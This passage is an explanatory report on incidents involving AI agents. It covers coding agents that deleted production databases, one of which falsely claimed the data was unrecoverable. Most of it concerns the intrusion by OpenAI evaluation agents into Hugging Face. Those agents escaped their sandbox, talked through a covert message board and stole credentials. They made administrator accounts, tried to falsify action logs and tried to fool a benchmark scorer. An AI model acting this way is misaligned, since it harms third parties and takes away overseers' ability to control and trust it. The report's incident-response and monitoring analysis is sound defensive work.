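The parties again emphasised different causes. Railway's chief executive called the agent a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, but acknowledged that it had used an old interface without the company's delayed deletion. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made it easy to create a token with more access than the work needed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane gave more weight to the surrounding systems than to the model. He wants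 confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. Approval by message is safer if the agent can't read the messages, because an agent can supply a name as easily as a person can.

When Crane questioned the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The explanation is plausible, but an investigator shouldn't treat it as a record of why the agent acted. A model writes such an answer afterwards, based on the conversation, and may get the facts wrong. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses, then falsely said that nobody could restore it. Fortune (2025) reports that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data himself.

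The Replit deletion also shows that telling an agent not to do something does little if it still has permission to do it. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. But the agent was working on a single database used for both development and real users. Replit responded by separating the two, so that the agent no longer had access to live data by default, whether or not it obeyed a freeze.

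### Recovering from an authorised deletion

Containment does little for a deletion that takes nine seconds. Revoking the agent's token prevents another deletion, but the data is already gone, so recovery depends on decisions the company made beforehand.

The most important precaution is to keep backups where the agent's credentials don't work. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its live data, and the call that deleted the live data appeared to delete the backups too. Its customers lost access to three months of reservations. Railway also keeps copies at another site, in case of fire or hardware failure, that customers' tokens don't control. Once Crane reached Railway's chief executive, two days after the deletion, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. A company that relies on its provider for recovery should find out in advance whom to call, because most of the delay came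 before the restoration began.

An outside copy also has to be recent. If a company backs up its database every night at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes it at 4 p.m., the company has to reconstruct 14 hours of records from payments, emails and whatever else survives.

The second measure is to make destructive operations reversible. Railway already held volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours before erasing them, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API, which scripts and agents use. Railway knew about this difference, which an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

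In a delayed deletion, the software marks the volume and schedules its data to be erased later. Anyone with the right permission can cancel until then, but this works only if somebody notices. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. The delay also covers only the deletion of the volume. An agent can sign in to the database and empty its tables without deleting the volume, so the company also needs a way to restore the database to an earlier moment.

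Even if AWS lost no data in December, customers in one region went without Cost Explorer for 13 hours, according to the newspaper. A company that lets agents rebuild live systems could keep the old environment running until the new one has passed its tests.

Finally, the log should record the user's request alongside the agent's action. Railway's call contained a token and a volume ID, and nothing in it showed whether an agent or a script had made it. Abdelwahab published a simplified version of the program that handles delayed deletions, which includes the ID of the user who started the deletion but has no field for an agent or a task. Replit keeps a fuller record, according to SaaStr. Its checkpoints now save the conversation with the agent together with the code and the state of the database, so an investigator can see what the user asked for just before the data changed without relying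 on the agent's explanation.

Such a record would also make the 48 hours more useful. A notice reading "volume scheduled for deletion" looks routine to a busy administrator. If it also included the agent's task, which was to fix a login problem in staging, she would have good reason to cancel the deletion.

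## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, seen by both response teams

At AWS and PocketOS, the company whose system failed had also run the agent, so its investigators could examine both. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had records of the break-in but didn't know who the intruder was, while OpenAI had the agents and their instructions but didn't know they had attacked another company. The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

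### The evaluation and the break-in

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that it never intended to release. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

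The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. But they exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied software packages, and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in that service. They then looked for material about the test on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the live site and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first running a command there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

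OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they counted 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages, and that 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

The damage to Hugging Face's users was small by comparison. The company's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. All five appeared to contain benchmark challenges and solutions.

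| Date in 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to the agents' message board, and the evaluation continues |
| 4–5 July | | The package service fails, and responders find that agents have taken it over |
| 7–8 July | | Evaluations resume, and agents reach the internet again |
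| 11–13 July | Agents enter live systems, and staff shut them out | Evaluations keep running |
| 16 July | Announces the intrusion | |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | A new alert leads staff to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | Recognises credentials that OpenAI has found | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
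| 21 July | | Announces its agents' role |

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses a language model to separate likely threats from daily noise in security telemetry, then looks for connections between the remaining signals. Connecting them was useful because most of the agents' probes were too weak to justify an alarm individually. Canale's risk formula combines weak signals on the same principle.

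The software found the intrusion, but according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a vendor's summary of the technical timeline, it rated the problem as less serious than it was and failed to page the on-call staff. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT company, says instead that nothing connected the signals. This seems to conflict with Hugging Face's own disclosure, which says the connections between signals exposed the intrusion. The severity rating is therefore the more likely weak point.

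The timing made this worse because 11 and 12 July fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Responders identified the dataset-processing component that the agents had used, shut it down and cut internal network access. The last action that investigators recovered was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. OpenAI dates the first disclosure of internal data from a Hugging Face worker to 04:38 on Saturday, so the agents had been inside for about 58 hours. The four and a half days given in many reports includes two days of preparation on other companies' systems.

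The case is good evidence that a language model can help find an intrusion made up of many weak signals. It doesn't show how many false alarms the same software raises in an ordinary week, which matters if a company wants it to page people at night.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face then had to find out what the agents had taken and changed. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The agents had worked from a test application that somebody had hosted at Modal, a cloud provider, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from there. The investigators translated these logs into commands and matched them against records from Hugging Face's own servers.

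The activity was uneven:

| Date | Actions recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

The agents took more than a quarter of their actions in the first two days, before they had obtained any internal data from Hugging Face's workers. The company could have seen little of this activity in its own logs.

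Grouping the actions into clusters, which averaged 2.8 actions each, still left a long record to review. An analyst who spent two minutes on every action would need 587 hours. Reviewing clusters at the same rate would take her 209 hours, or more than five working weeks. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. An investigator had to read each attempt to learn whether it had failed, so she couldn't skip the failures.

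Hugging Face therefore used its own agents to analyze the log. The agents put events in order, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and tried to separate real damage from activity that only looked harmful. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Finding the stolen credentials was the most urgent task. The intruding agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they copied, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. Replacing only those would have left the intruder able to use the rest. The agents had also left the encryption key in the logs, and the investigators recovered it and read the remaining secrets.

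The log also contained unintentional false leads. SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says it mixed events with the agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like malicious software. An investigator who believed every line would have looked for attacks that never happened. SANS suggests rebuilding systems from copies known to be clean, because a reconstructed attack path may be partly fictional. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised core servers.

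A language model can also make mistakes when it reads such a log. Hugging Face based some of its most important conclusions on other evidence. It compared its published software packages with their expected digital fingerprints and used network records to rule out bulk copying from an internal database.

### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried this analysis with leading models that other companies host. This required sending the models real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests. ZenML identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic.

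The refusals happen because the provider sees the text of a request but can't easily tell who sent it. A responder might paste in an encoded program and ask what it does and how to decode the rest. Someone who had found the same program and wanted to reuse it might send exactly the same request, so a rule strict enough to stop that person will often stop the responder too.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a company that has them can run the model on its own computers without a provider checking each request. Running GLM-5.2 this way also kept the attack data inside Hugging Face. The logs contained working passwords and keys, and sending them to a provider would have created more copies to protect.

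Providers could also verify defenders in advance. Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*. Verification could reduce refusals, but the customer would still have to send its secrets to an outside company and rely on that company's service being available.

The case soon became part of a wider debate about whether governments should restrict downloadable models. The chipmaker Nvidia cited it when launching an alliance to promote open security tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open access could help attackers at least as much as defenders in some areas, and that testing before release should settle the question. Hugging Face's experience supports only the narrower conclusion that one defender needed a model it controlled. It doesn't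 establish how much attackers gain from the same models. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a local model before an incident, so that they already know its limits when one occurs.

### OpenAI's earlier warnings

The agents had begun leaving notes for one another in the package service in May. On 26 May, some of them used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. OpenAI says an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around that time.

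On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program checks which services the machines on a network offer. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Port sweeps are a normal part of hacking, and the agents were taking a hacking test, which partly explained the activity. The agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before.

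Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that pointed to a complete takeover. They shut down the service, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the service without the credential that all the agents had shared. They also reported the flaw to the software's developer.

That was a reasonable response to a compromised server, but it didn't deal with agents that were still looking for a way out. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. An agent reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and the agents had a new message board by that afternoon.

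Staff had learned about the message board on 27 June, and responders described it that month. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand its importance. If they had, they might have asked, before restarting the test, what the agents were telling each other.

### The alert of 19 July and the matching credentials

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. The announcement omitted details such as hostnames or account names, which other companies could have searched for in their logs. Publishing them might have warned a human attacker, but it might also have helped OpenAI identify the model sooner.

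At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related activity involving accounts for the package service. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, in a separate series of events that did not directly involve Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and created a new administrator account.

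The connection came from files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in these files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the story.

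A shared credential alone would not have proved the link, because two intruders can steal the same password. Hugging Face then reported that its evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI immediately recognised the server name, which would mean little to an outsider.

### Containing a group of agents

OpenAI's responders had to stop much more than one program. Some of the software they removed ran in pods, which are units of software running on a shared group of servers.

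| Target | What OpenAI did | What could have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Running software | Terminated six pods that the models had created | Software left by an agent keeps running after the agent stops |
| Messages | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages | New agents read the stored methods and credentials |
| Accounts | Removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created | Another agent signs in with one of them |
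| The evaluation | Stopped active runs and blocked new ones | The next run starts a fresh set of agents |
| Network | Initially denied research workloads all outbound connections | Agents use another route to the internet |
| Models | Shut down the research model's family and locked away its weights | Another team starts the same model for a different experiment |

The first three steps took place in the early hours of 20 July, but the last took more than a week. OpenAI reported that all workloads for the model family were shut down by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. A company can't stop every copy of a model unless it knows where they all are, and on 29 July staff found and shut down one more saved version of a model from the same family.

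Revoking one credential or stopping one agent would have achieved little because the agents shared what they found. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Even if that agent had then been stopped and one credential revoked, every other reader of the board would still have had 13 working credentials.

Some of the stolen material could also be used to create new credentials. Anyone with the secret key that signs a service's tokens can make more, so the owner has to replace the key as well as revoke the tokens. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, which did not need the original agents to be running. In the Drift theft, by contrast, revoking the stolen tokens at least closed the first way in.

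The individual agents were short-lived too. ZenML describes agents that started each time with a new identity and machine name, downloaded their tools again and continued the campaign. By the time an analyst blocked an agent by its machine name, that agent would already have been gone.

A company with ordinary agents can face a smaller version of the problem. Suppose Dana's employer runs forty copies of its invoice agent that share a folder of notes. One copy finds a password for a supplier's website in an email and saves it in the folder, and another uses it to create a new account on the site. If the security team stops the first copy, the second still has the password. If the supplier changes the password, the new account still works. If the team stops all forty copies but leaves the scheduler on, forty more start the next morning and read the same folder.

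A response team should block new agents from starting, then stop the current ones. It should cut off their shared folder before they can copy its contents elsewhere, and replace signing keys before issuing new tokens. It should also keep a copy of the folder, because the notes in it may be the best record of what the agents did. OpenAI preserved the contents of the outside storage account before removing them, and the link to Hugging Face came from those files.

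### The five questions across two companies

| Question | What Hugging Face could establish | What OpenAI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Nobody it could name | Its researchers had started an evaluation, but nobody had asked for an attack |
| Which agent acted? | An autonomous system running an unknown model | Two models and about 700 agents |
| Under what authority? | The agents used stolen credentials | Some of the credentials had been lying in public datasets |
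| What did it do? | About 17,600 actions, many of them failures | Activity inside OpenAI and at other companies |
| What content prompted it? | Only an inference from the agents' behaviour | Task instructions, messages from other agents and the models' written reasoning |

Hugging Face correctly concluded before 20 July that it was dealing with an agent. Help Net Security's summary of a Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem lists the signs: the intruder repeated actions that had already worked, followed brilliant moves with pointless commands, and took roundabout routes that no person would choose. These signs may fade as agents improve, and they don't identify the agent's owner.

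The fifth question shows most clearly what a victim can't learn from its own logs. Hugging Face believed the agents had come to steal solutions to the benchmark, and OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation. METR and Redwood, which studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, disagree. According to Forlini, they found that the agents could already generate answers before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents spent most of their remaining effort on making those answers pass as earned in the automatic scoring, and they broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents tried to falsify records of their actions, but OpenAI reports that the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see were unaffected.

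The two explanations suggest different precautions. If agents are trying to get the solutions, the company should keep the solutions somewhere safer. If they are trying to fool the scorer, it also has to protect the scoring system and check how agents reached their answers. Forlini notes that OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how much the wording contributed.

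### OpenAI's new monitoring and its critics

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system reads a model's tool calls and its chain of thought, the text the model writes as it reasons towards its next step. This could have helped because the agents often wrote down their plans. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused such monitoring more on its own staff's use of coding agents than on research runs.

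The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it about an incident it had already studied closely. OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same period. It also doesn't say whether "more than a day before" the breach means before 9 July, when agents took over the test application at Modal. The alert might have come in time to protect Hugging Face but too late for the application's owner.

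OpenAI's staff did not act on the alert they received on 27 June, so the company has also changed how staff are expected to respond. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it, because the agents really were moving through the network and staff could not have shown that the alert was false.

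Under the same rule, staff would have paused the evaluation by 13:03 UTC on 19 July, even if both half-hours had run out. That was an hour and 40 minutes before agents began reading the 956 secrets.

Outside experts judged the earlier response more harshly. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security consultant Jake Williams argues that OpenAI's team knew agents were attacking the package service and still did not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit objects that OpenAI tells defenders to learn from the incident but gives them little in the report that they can use. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

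Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that OpenAI made a familiar design mistake by isolating the agents from each other but connecting them all to one service that had network access. Engineers who build web browsers assume that hostile code will eventually escape its isolation, and they plan for it. OpenAI, by contrast, calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, and says companies need to change their assumptions about attackers.

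Horatau is right about the cause. Better separation and a different decision on 27 June would probably have prevented the intrusion, and neither requires a new theory of AI. But his argument doesn't cover the response. Human intruders seldom try thousands of paths in a weekend, pass each discovery to hundreds of others and return through a new route within two days of losing the old one. OpenAI's response to the takeover of 5 July was not enough because it was much like a company's response to an ordinary intruder.

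### Who is legally responsible

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. According to Help Net Security, it later resolved its dispute with OpenAI by joining the Trusted Access programme. The resolution did not settle who should pay when an agent under test damages another company.

Schneier asked in August why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. Intent is an obvious difficulty, because a prosecutor would probably have to show that someone at the company meant the agents to enter the systems involved, or knew that they were doing so. Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it did not intend its agents' actions.

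The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports.

The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, quoted by Help Net Security, warns that companies without strict governance and human oversight of their agents risk liability for negligence. A negligence claim would depend less on what OpenAI intended than on what it could have predicted, so the warnings between May and early July would probably be important. OpenAI's report is the most detailed public account of them. The company could argue that its agents used a previously unknown flaw and that it had already acted on the earlier ones. Its opponents could reply that the particular flaw matters little if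 agents had already escaped through the same service in May.

European law has a different gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web points out that this duty applies only once a provider has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, also took part, so the duty might still cover some of the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did.

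### What an ordinary company can infer

The incident doesn't show how often a company's own agents will attack someone, because OpenAI's agents worked under conditions that mostly don't apply to an agent that, for example, follows up on unpaid invoices. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, trained the main model to be unusually persistent, and given some agents far more time to reason than its commercial products allow. It had also given the agents hacking tasks, more than a fifth of which no model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

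OpenAI's later experiments suggest the conditions mattered a great deal. Models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI also tested an automatic reviewer that checks tool calls before they run, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are preliminary, come from the company that sells the products, and still concern hacking tasks.

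Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also broke into real systems during pre-release tests. The problem therefore isn't limited to OpenAI, but these incidents also happened during AI labs' own tests. Such cases don't support the Cloud Security Alliance's view that rogue behaviour by agents is the norm.

The agents gained the most access at Hugging Face through ordinary weaknesses that a human intruder could also have used. An old configuration error gave one shared credential administrator rights across several groups of servers, and signing keys were stored where a compromised program could read them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the usual remedies, including least privilege, short-lived credentials, and monitoring for software accounts that behave like a very fast person. The outcome alerts that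 Elastic recommended after the intrusion serve the same purpose.

Decoys may work especially well against agents. A company can leave a fake password where no legitimate program would need it and raise an alarm when anything tries to use it. SANS Institute argues that agents can't easily tell the fake from a real password, and an agent that tries every password it finds will probably try the fake too. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems. The alarm would be much easier to interpret than a behavioural alert, provided the company's own agents don't also search for passwords.

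Companies that run many agents can also learn from OpenAI's decision on 27 June. IANS advises them to define in advance when unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, and to look at activity across runs, because an act that seems harmless in one run may be part of a pattern. They should also decide who may stop every copy of an agent, including at weekends. All three of OpenAI's dated alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on a Saturday or Sunday.
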